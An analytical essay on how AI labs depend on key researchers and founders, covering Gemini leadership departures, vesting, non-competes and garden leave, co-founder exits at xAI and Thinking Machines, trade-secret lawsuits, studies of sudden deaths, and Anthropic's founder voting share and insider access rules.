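| Oriol Vinyals | Technical lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop | 12 |

Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5% on the news. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was already months behind its June target. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile released much stronger models.

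Google then recovered. On 28 October the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first. Carbon, which only selected users could try, scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

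The models probably contain a great deal of work that the people who left had done or directed, so they don't show that Google could replace its technical leads within months. Hassabis already wrote of "great progress" on Gemini 4 in his memo of 5 August, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* by Pichai and Hassabis. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If Carbon took as long, Google finished pretraining it around the end of March 2026, when all three technical leads were still there. Labs may work faster now, but they make the main decisions about a model before they train it. Work that Shazeer had contributed to also came out after his first resignation, since Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model still lists him as an author.

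The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro is equally poor evidence that Google needed Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals. Google had planned to launch the model in June, so most of the work must have been done before Shazeer announced his departure. The three had not prevented the delay, and the project's troubles may have made it easier for them to leave.

Google's results do give some evidence about the final stages of the work, because Google did without three of its best-known researchers when it post-trained the Gemini 4 models, tested them, and decided when they were good enough. It also had a successor ready for Hassabis, so replacing him in daily management took almost no time. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, had worked there for 13 years and actually ran it from day to day, according to Peers' *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*.

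Choosing the design of a future model is a different matter, and that is the job OpenAI gave Shazeer. If Google now makes worse choices, outsiders will see it only when Google releases a model that it began after August 2026. GPT-4.5 took OpenAI about two years, so that may not happen until 2028. Even then the comparison will be difficult, because Google will have hired other people and AI will be doing more of the research.

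The case also applies less to smaller companies, because Google has thousands of researchers and its own chips. A company with a few dozen staff would have far fewer people to fall back on after losing three technical leads.

### Pay that people lose by leaving

Most large technology companies pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, meaning that employees receive them in instalments over several years and lose the rest if they leave. At the end of September 2024, Alphabet's staff held 344 million unvested share units, worth about $41 billion at the share prices on the dates they were granted. In the first nine months of that year, staff lost 29 million units, worth about $3.2 billion, presumably mostly because people left.

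Vesting reduces a key person's leverage by making her less likely to leave when her employer overrules her. In the invented example, the lab left the researcher's access unchanged because the expected cost of restricting it was twice the $150 million benefit. If her unvested shares cut the chance that she would leave from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost would be 0.2 × 6 × $100 million = $120 million, and the lab would restrict her access.

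Vesting works least well on the people a lab most fears losing. A rival can replace the shares a top researcher would give up by leaving, but few rivals would do this for an ordinary engineer. Top researchers now get enormous offers, as Meta's pursuit of Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, showed in 2025. Shares also do little to keep people who want to leave on principle, such as the Google employees who said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon.

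Google does not seem to have made the $2.7 billion conditional on Shazeer staying. Under American accounting rules, money that someone would forfeit by leaving usually counts as pay for future work, which a buyer cannot book as goodwill, and Alphabet booked nearly all of the deal as goodwill. Shazeer may well have had vesting shares too, but neither he nor Google has published his contract.

Vesting doesn't limit access, and it can make an employee's last months riskier. Someone who has accepted another job has a good reason to keep quiet until the next instalment arrives, and until then she can still read and change everything she could before.

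### Non-competes in Britain and California

A *non-compete* is a contract term that forbids someone to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce non-competes that protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and last no longer than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. California, where Google is based, has treated nearly all non-competes as void since the nineteenth century. Labs there can sue employees who take confidential files, but they cannot stop employees from joining a rival immediately after leaving.

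A one-year non-compete is a serious penalty because a researcher's knowledge of the newest training methods may be worth much less to a rival after 12 months. A British researcher with such a contract therefore has less bargaining power than a Californian one. The non-compete protects the lab's secrets, but if she leaves anyway, the lab loses her work just as quickly and needs just as long to replace her.

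Long non-competes also weaken staff who refuse to take part in something dangerous. If OpenAI had been in London in November 2023 and had held its employees to year-long non-competes, the board could have treated their threat to move to Microsoft as mostly a bluff. A chief executive could likewise discount threats to leave from staff who objected to a reckless project. Any rule that makes key people easier to overrule has this drawback, because it applies whether or not they are right.

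### The weeks between resigning and leaving

In Britain, senior staff commonly have to give several months' notice. Their employer can put them on *garden leave*, paying them to stay at home until the notice period ends. They remain employees, so they cannot start work for a rival, and the employer can close their accounts on the first day. In California, an employee can normally resign without notice, so a lab can offer to pay someone to stay at home but can't make them accept.

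Garden leave controls access better than vesting or a non-compete does. A researcher who has agreed to join a competitor has the most reason to copy files, and she may still have permission to read nearly everything. When Shazeer announced his move, it was unclear when he would leave Google, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI*. If he stayed for a while with his access unchanged, he could see Gemini's most valuable secrets while committed to its main rival. Google has not said how it handled his access, and nothing suggests that he misused anything.

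Closing accounts helps only once the lab knows somebody is leaving. If the lab cuts pay or cancels shares when people announce early, they will announce late. Paid leave reduces what they lose by announcing early. A lab also needs protection that does not depend on knowing anyone's plans, such as second-person review and alerts for unusually large downloads.

A researcher's last weeks are also the best chance to transfer her knowledge, and a lab that sends her home at once loses that chance. Asking her questions later is a poor substitute, as the engineers interviewed at JetBrains and elsewhere had found with departed colleagues. One compromise is to close her accounts and ask her to work beside her successor for a few weeks, with the successor at the keyboard. She could talk through an old failed run and explain which data mixtures the team had rejected, without being able to change or copy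 anything. Collins's laser builders learned in a similar way. The successor's mistakes would also show the lab what knowledge it was about to lose, while she could still correct them.

Google tried something different with Dean. Alphabet became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its supplier of computing power, and Pichai wrote that the two companies would collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems. Dean told The New York Times that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest, a freedom that Alphabet shares could not have given him. The investment gives Google a share of what he builds and some continuing contact with him, but no right to his working time, and he has less reason than before to tell Google what he learns.

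## xAI and Thinking Machines: labs that lost their co-founders

Google had thousands of other researchers when Gemini's technical leads left. xAI and Thinking Machines were younger and smaller, and lost a much larger share of the people who knew how the labs worked. All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders left xAI, yet less than five months later it released a model close to the best in the world. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders and had far less money than xAI. It released a respectable first model but has stayed well behind the leaders.

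### All eleven co-founders

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, mostly with researchers from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen were the last two co-founders to leave, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

| When | Who | Role | Reason, as far as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure engineer | Returned to OpenAI |
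| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | Researcher, formerly at Google | Went to work on AI for mathematics |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | Started an investment firm with an interest in AI safety |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Researcher, formerly at Microsoft | Illness |
| 10 February 2026 | Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | Unclear |
| Within a day of Wu | Jimmy Ba | Researcher, co-author of the paper on Adam, a standard optimizer | Reported tension over demands for better models |
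| By mid-March 2026 | Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard, a project to build an AI office worker | Unclear; he had run it for only weeks |
| By mid-March 2026 | Zihang Dai | Researcher | Unclear |
| 12 March 2026 | Guodong Zhang | Ran image generation | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss | Led pretraining | Unclear |
| 27 March 2026 | Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | Unclear |

Eight of Musk's eleven co-founders at xAI left in the first three months of 2026, and about a dozen senior engineers had also left. xAI reportedly paused Macrohard when Pohlen left (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*).

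On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI had been badly built at the start and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. He also admitted that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In February he had told staff that the exits were part of a planned reorganisation and that some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones. But The Next Web concluded that xAI's problems were organisational and that no amount of capital could restore a research culture once its creators had gone.

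Musk had good reason to make the exits look deliberate. But if he did push some of the founders out, he must have thought he could manage without them. Either way, nobody has reported a founder winning a concession by threatening to leave. Musk controlled the company and its money, so the founders had much less leverage than OpenAI's staff had over a board of outsiders. He also had to look for replacements in a hurry. He hired two people from Cursor, a start-up that makes a popular AI coding tool, and said that he and a colleague were reviewing job applications that xAI had rejected.

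### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7

xAI had been at the top before. In July 2025, when nine of the eleven founders were still there, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 highest on its index, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. It then fell behind.

Artificial Analysis changes its index from time to time, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Grok 4.3 scored 53 when it came out in April 2026, but 38 on the version in use by July. The score of 54 in Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) is comparable with the 38, not the 53. The table uses the July version throughout.

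| Model | Release | Score | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 38 | Well behind the leaders |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 54 | Fourth |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 61 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, behind only Anthropic's models |

Artificial Analysis (2026) judged that the August result put the company back at the frontier, only two points behind Anthropic's best model. By then the company had changed its name to SpaceXAI, because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought it in February.

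The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) imply that Grok 4.5 fell from fourth place to seventh in its first eight days, as three newer models passed it. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). It came out on 21 September and ranked fifth on a test of professional tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it scored 10% on one of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, on which GPT-6, released three weeks earlier, scored almost 100%. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder index, on which Grok 4.6 scores 31, against a median of 43 for models in its price range.

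SpaceXAI recovered enough to compete on price and on some kinds of office work, and was briefly close to the best overall. Even in August, this somewhat overstated its position, because OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger unreleased models. "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic," the fund manager John Belton told Axios.

### How long the recovery took

Grok 4.5 appeared 103 days after Nordeen left, and Grok 4.6 after 138 days. Neither figure cleanly measures how long replacement took, because Kroiss may have done much of the work on both models before he left. Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. SpaceXAI has not said when it trained the model, but if the gap between the end of pretraining and release was as long as it was for OpenAI's GPT-4, pretraining would have ended in December 2025, when Kroiss was still in charge. The engineers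 made Grok 4.6 largely by training Grok 4.5 for longer, on AI-generated reasoning data and high-quality engineering data, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

Grok 4.7 is better evidence because it has a new *base model*, the model that pretraining produces (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). It came out almost six months after Kroiss left, so his successors probably did a good part of that pretraining themselves, even if he had helped to plan it. If the standard is a competent new base model, six months is a reasonable estimate of how long SpaceXAI needed to replace its head of pretraining. By the standard of the leading models, it has not yet fully replaced him.

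Nobody can tell how good Grok would be if the founders had stayed. It might be no better, since the company was falling behind while they led it. Most of the engineers who had worked on earlier Grok models were presumably still there in April, along with the code and saved models, and some of them may have known more than the founders about managing a training run day to day. A founder's title is no better than a vice-president's as a guide to how long someone would take to replace.

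### What Musk could buy

Computing power alone cannot explain the recovery. When Musk admitted that xAI's coding tools were not competitive, the company already had Colossus, a cluster of more than 200,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, about 200 times as many as Meta used for OPT-175B. A cluster that large does make some mistakes less damaging, because a lab that can run large trials side by side depends less on one person guessing right the first time. The chips also let SpaceXAI triple the size of its model.

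SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and Cursor worked with SpaceXAI on training Grok 4.5, according to Quartz (2026). Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November. A company that makes a coding tool can learn which AI suggestions programmers keep and which they delete, and that record is valuable for training a coding model. It also has engineers who know what makes such a model useful. Musk lacked this knowledge in March, and hiring two of Cursor's staff evidently did not satisfy him.

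The price was about 22 times the $2.7 billion that Google paid in the Shazeer deal, though the two sums are not directly comparable because most of the price paid for a fast-growing business. SpaceX could pay in its own shares and had just raised money in the largest stock-market listing on record. Very few AI companies have either option. For a company this rich, buying a whole team is a quick way to shorten *T*. But the bought team will have its own key people, who now know how much the acquisition cost.

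### Thinking Machines without the money

Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several former colleagues. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She explained that the role had been hard on her health and that she would prefer narrower work. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. By then, three of the four who left had moved a second time or were about to, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Wall Street Journal.

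| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines | First destination | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Autumn 2025 | Meta | Announced in September 2026 that he was leaving |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | Summer 2026 | OpenAI, reportedly | |

Zoph had been chief technology officer, and Murati named Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the machine-learning software PyTorch, as his successor the same day. The quick appointment is little evidence of how long Chintala needed to learn what Zoph knew.

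Thinking Machines' first product was Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models. The company released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, about 17 months after its launch and after three of the four had left. According to Willison's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first among American models with public weights.

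Inkling, Thinking Machines' first model, scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, 13 points below xAI's Grok 4.5, which was released a week earlier. Two weeks after Inkling, a smaller version with less than a third of the parameters came within a point of it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). xAI's April model had scored 38 on the same version of the index, so Thinking Machines, despite losing most of its best-known founders, did slightly better with its first model than the much richer xAI had done three months earlier.

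Part of the explanation is that Thinking Machines did not have to work out everything itself. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it used data generated by other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training. Anyone who can run a model with published weights can get some of its makers' know-how from it. A small lab can partly replace a departed post-training expert this way, but it will tend to end up behind the models it learns from. Thinking Machines, however, has chosen not to compete for the top of the rankings. It sells customisation, and a good open model may be enough for that.

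SpaceXAI moved past this level within three months, while Thinking Machines has since released only a small model, Inkling 2 Mini, and was already training larger ones in July. The two companies had lost similar kinds of people. The obvious differences between them are money, chips and Cursor, which probably matter more than who left. The comparison is weaker because Thinking Machines was not trying to do the same thing.

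### Who chooses the date

Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years, then went to OpenAI in 2023 and on to Thinking Machines. In 2025 Meta offered him a package that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price. He turned it down but joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side has published. He told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving.

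Meta had launched Muse, a family of models with an AI assistant, the day before. A person briefed on the matter told Albergotti (2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*) that Tulloch had been delaying his departure until the launch succeeded. So he chose a date that suited his employer. By contrast, OpenAI's three safety researchers learned their departure date from a manager and a security guard.

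The delay was considerate, and it may also have protected his reputation or his pay. It helped Meta less than it might seem. A lab can best spare the people who made a model when the model launches, but that is also when the lab is deciding the design and data of the next one, and those decisions depend most on a few people's judgement. The value of the delay also depends on whether Meta knew he was planning to leave, which nobody has reported. If it did, it had time to put a successor beside him and narrow his access. Otherwise, he went on working in Meta's most important AI team while planning to leave, and the company could take no precautions.

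Short stays also change what a lab gains from a hire. Tulloch spent about 11 months at Meta, and Zoph and Metz spent about seven at OpenAI. That is long enough to contribute general skill and learn a good deal about the new employer's methods, but hardly long enough to become the person who understands why the last two training runs went wrong. Rapid movement may therefore produce fewer researchers whom one lab cannot do without, and more who know the methods of several labs.

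### What leavers may take

Under American law, an employee who leaves may not take documents, code or data, or use trade secrets she remembers, but she may take her general skill and experience. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court may not simply forbid someone to take a job. It may put conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse secrets, not just that she knows them.

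xAI has tested these rules twice. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares and copied confidential material about Grok to a personal system on 25 July, then resigned on 28 July. The company says it noticed on 11 August, in a routine check of its security logs. In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material. That was a strong remedy, and a quick one by the standards of courts.

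The dates in the complaint matter more for access control than the ruling. If xAI's account is right, the copying happened three days before Li resigned, so closing his accounts when he resigned would have been too late, and the logs that recorded the copying went unread for 17 days. Responding to an alert the same afternoon would have done more than the lawsuit. Li's sale of his shares was also a warning sign, although many people sell shares and stay.

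In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but hardly anything that OpenAI did. She allowed xAI to file an amended complaint. A lab can therefore act against a leaver who copies files, if it has logs, but will struggle to hold a rival responsible for hiring that person. Apple is now making a more specific accusation. According to Axios, it alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job applicants. Axios counts more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI.

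Neither kind of suit helps with tacit knowledge. California requires a company to identify with reasonable particularity the secret it is suing over, and a lab can't do that for know-how it has never managed to write down. Even if the lab won completely, it would not get the know-how back.

### Evidence from sudden deaths

xAI and Thinking Machines have a weakness as evidence on what losing someone costs. People leave companies that are already in trouble, and employers push out the people they think they can spare, so what happens afterwards may have other causes. Several economists have got round this by studying unexpected deaths, which have little to do with how a firm was doing. They compare each affected firm or team with a similar one in which nobody died.

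*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2013) studies several hundred young Norwegian firms whose founder and majority owner had died. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) follows the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses patents and tax records to follow the colleagues of American inventors who died early. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) looks at 34,000 deaths of ordinary workers in Germany.

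| Who died | What happened, compared with similar cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and majority owner | Sales about 60% lower and employment about 17% lower after some four years | Becker and Hvide |
| Star scientist | Co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, 5% to 8% lower for good | Azoulay and colleagues |
| Inventor | Co-inventors' patents, weighted by citations, 15% lower after eight years, and their earnings 4% lower | Jaravel and colleagues |
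| Ordinary worker | Remaining colleagues' wages slightly higher on average, and they were likelier to stay | Jäger and Heining |

The founder result is by far the largest, but it does not apply neatly to xAI's eleven co-founders. Becker and Hvide's founders owned most of their firms, so Musk is the closer match, and he stayed. Murati also stayed, at least through the four departures. The firms in Becker and Hvide's study were also mostly tiny, and a founder of a tiny firm may be its main salesman, its main technician and the only person the bank trusts. A company with thousands of chips and hundreds of engineers has more to fall back on when a founder leaves.

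Scientists and inventors are a closer comparison for a research lab, and the effects found for them are much smaller. Azoulay and colleagues found that losing a star hurt people who worked on similar ideas more than those who worked nearby or were socially close, which fits a dependence on the star's thinking. Jaravel and colleagues found the damage concentrated in close-knit teams whose members had worked together for a long time, as one would expect if much of the lost knowledge was collective. Neither study measured the effect on the employer, and a 15% fall in the output of a dead inventor's closest colleagues could be a very small fall for the whole firm. But a frontier lab depends heavily on a few large runs, so a small loss of judgement in the wrong place could do more damage than the averages suggest.

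In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 star scientists. After a star died, former collaborators published about a fifth less in the star's field. Outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he was alive. Musk's claim that xAI needed a fresh start is self-serving, but this study makes it more plausible, because people may also be reluctant to contradict a founder who is hard to replace.

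Studies of scientists' deaths probably overstate the harm from a departure that a lab can prepare for, because a scientist who resigns can give notice and answer questions afterward. But these studies also leave out the benefit to a competitor that hires the departing scientist, as OpenAI did when Shazeer left Google.

Jäger and Heining's study found the smallest effects but is perhaps the most directly relevant to leverage. After a worker died, the wages of coworkers in the same occupation rose, and they rose more where few outsiders had the necessary skills. Those wages would not have changed if firms could easily hire a replacement. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations fell, presumably because their work was worth less without that person.

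When a specialist leaves a training team, those who remain gain leverage. Suppose three people can diagnose a failing run. If one leaves, the other two cover for her and the lab loses perhaps $10 million a month. If all three leave, it loses $100 million a month. Suppose also that a specialist whose access is limited has a 0.5 chance of resigning, and that finding a replacement takes six months. Limiting the first specialist's access then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 6 × $10 million = $30 million. Once the other two have left, limiting the last one's access has an expected cost of 0.5 × 6 × $100 million = $300 million, although she may know nothing that the first did not. A lab that has just lost two such people therefore has the most reason to limit the third one's access, but doing so also has the highest expected cost.

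## Anthropic, 2026: founders' votes and rules for insiders

While xAI was losing its co-founders, Anthropic kept its own. When it went public in November 2026, it also gave seven of them a majority of the general shareholder vote. Unlike a specialist's leverage, which lasts only while her employer needs her work and can't find anyone else to do it, a founder's vote counts even if a deputy could take over her job.

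### One share with half the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in all | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
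| F | A company of seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

General votes decide most questions that come before shareholders, including who fills the other three seats on the board.

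The seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Any four of them can decide how the Class F share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, its votes split in proportion to the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so a quarrel among the founders cannot block a decision. The 50.1% also stays the same when Anthropic issues new shares or the founders give theirs away, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

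Anthropic did not assign these votes based on who knows how to train models. Clark and Daniela Amodei, who came from policy and operations, each have a say in the Class F vote. Benjamin Mann, who helped build GPT-3, has none, although he has been at Anthropic since it began and co-leads its experimental arm. A footnote in the filing does describe him as "often referred to as a co-founder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If Mann resigned, Anthropic might lose know-how, but the balance of votes would not change. Clark's resignation would be more likely to change the balance of votes without a loss of know-how.

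Founders can use their leverage to get extra votes while investors think they are irreplaceable, and keep those votes after they have become replaceable. Before its listing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors may have agreed because they feared losing the founders. They may also have seen the request as normal, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

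### Who can overrule whom

Public shareholders cannot overrule the founders. The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees (one place was vacant in October) with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, a majority, which can replace the chief executive.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They must notify the board's nominating committee before choosing a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require the committee to be independent, but *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, so she can serve on it.

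The trust has to fill its board seats to have a majority in practice. In early October 2026, before the listing, one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, Dario Amodei broke ties as chief executive, so he could have carried a vote that the trust's directors opposed.

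The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree, presumably by voting their Class E shares. An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had complained that a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. On Mowshowitz's reading, since the listing the founders would need the support of the employees, who know the company better than its investors do.

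Class E gives Anthropic's staff a formal vote that does not depend on threatening to leave, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023. But the most important known use of that vote is to help the founders against the people who oversee them, roughly as OpenAI's staff helped Sam Altman. The founders need the employees' consent, and staff who lost confidence in them could withhold it. They probably would not, because a public fight might lower the price of their shares and the founders run the company they work for.

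If the trust's directors dismissed a founder, they would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. They would clearly have the legal power to dismiss her, but her colleagues could legally follow her to a rival. Anthropic's directors could prepare better than OpenAI's did by having a successor ready and explaining their reasons, though neither would help much if most of the staff preferred the founder.

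It is also unclear who could stop the release of a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide. Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing does show who can pause a release, and that the real test is whether they would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target.

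The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who applies the policy. Kaplan, also the chief science officer, took over the latter post from McCandlish in October 2024, so the first decision belonged to two of the seven people who now control the Class F share. OpenAI's chief executive also decides first, but a safety committee of the nonprofit has explicit authority to halt a release, and the nonprofit can remove every director of the company.

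### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then it keeps its 50.1%, however few people are left to vote it. If a majority of those remaining decides, and nobody replaces those who leave, each departure gives the others more power:

| Founders remaining | Enough to control 50.1% of general votes |
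|---|---|
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | The share ends |

Departures from a training team similarly give the specialists who stay more influence, so a founder who is also one of the last people able to judge a training run would gain influence in both ways.

But Dina reports that the founders can name confidential, ranked successors, presumably to take their places. If they do, the group may not shrink as the table suggests, and outsiders will not know who comes next. A successor can inherit a founder's vote immediately but has to acquire her know-how, so the vote could pass to someone who cannot do her work.

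Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board will take longer. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They may judge people and budgets well, but would need someone else to tell them whether a training run was safe.

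### "Distinctly equipped"

Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI when they disliked its direction, and have designed a company that investors cannot easily pressure. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, cannot vote their shares on general matters. If shareholders wanted a model released before Anthropic had finished testing it, the founders could refuse without losing their seats.

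Wise replies that shareholders have to take the founders' fitness on faith, since they can't change it by voting. Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped select the first trustees. Both objections are reasonable, because good character in 2021 is only modest evidence of how people will behave when running a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

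The stronger objection is that Anthropic's reason implies that the company depends on key people. If only these seven can be trusted with the mission, the mission is at risk whenever one of them leaves or changes their mind. Managers who want to entrench themselves also have an incentive to say that nobody else could do the job. Still, the trust makes Anthropic's founders easier to remove than a founder who controls every board seat, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that.

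Anthropic also acknowledges that it depends on its chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks in about 94 pages of warnings to investors. Most companies warn investors that they depend on their leaders, so the warning is weak evidence of unusual dependence. But a reputation is even harder to hand over than know-how, so training a deputy would not help.

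### Rules for a founder who does research

Some of the founders do technical work as well as vote, whereas a chief executive with a vote has little reason to touch the training code. McCandlish moved from chief technology officer to chief architect in October 2025, a role in which he works on pretraining, according to TechCrunch. Nothing suggests that he or any other founder has misused their access, but it still matters what would stop one who tried.

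AI labs publish little about controls on their own staff, and what they publish mostly concerns the weights:

| Company | Published rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Two people must authorise access to the weights, and systems limit how much data can leave | Whether a change to training data or reward signals needs the same approval |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Several people must approve a grant of access to stored research weights | What one person may do once she has access |
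| Google DeepMind, 2024 | At the middle of its security levels, staff outside the core research team lose the ability to reach the weights alone, with exceptions for business need | What binds the core research team |

Google's rule is the most revealing because it exempted the people a lab finds hardest to replace. Its next level would have limited solo access to "a very small set of individuals". Google has since replaced these levels with ones from the research organisation RAND. The exemption was practical because people who train a model need to handle its weights all day. But a control that exempts the core team mainly restricts staff whom a lab could easily restrict anyway.

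None of these documents explicitly binds or exempts founders. As far as outsiders know, no leading lab has published who reviews changes that a co-founder or head of research makes to the training code. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lab applies its ordinary rules to them or lets a founder approve her own exceptions.

Anthropic has come closest to addressing the problem. Its July 2026 safety policy would eventually restrict even chief executives, but only as a rule for the whole industry. Waiting for rivals makes much less sense here than it does before a pause in training, which would slow a lab down a lot. Requiring a second competent person to approve a founder's changes would take some of that person's time, and Anthropic's rivals would gain very little.

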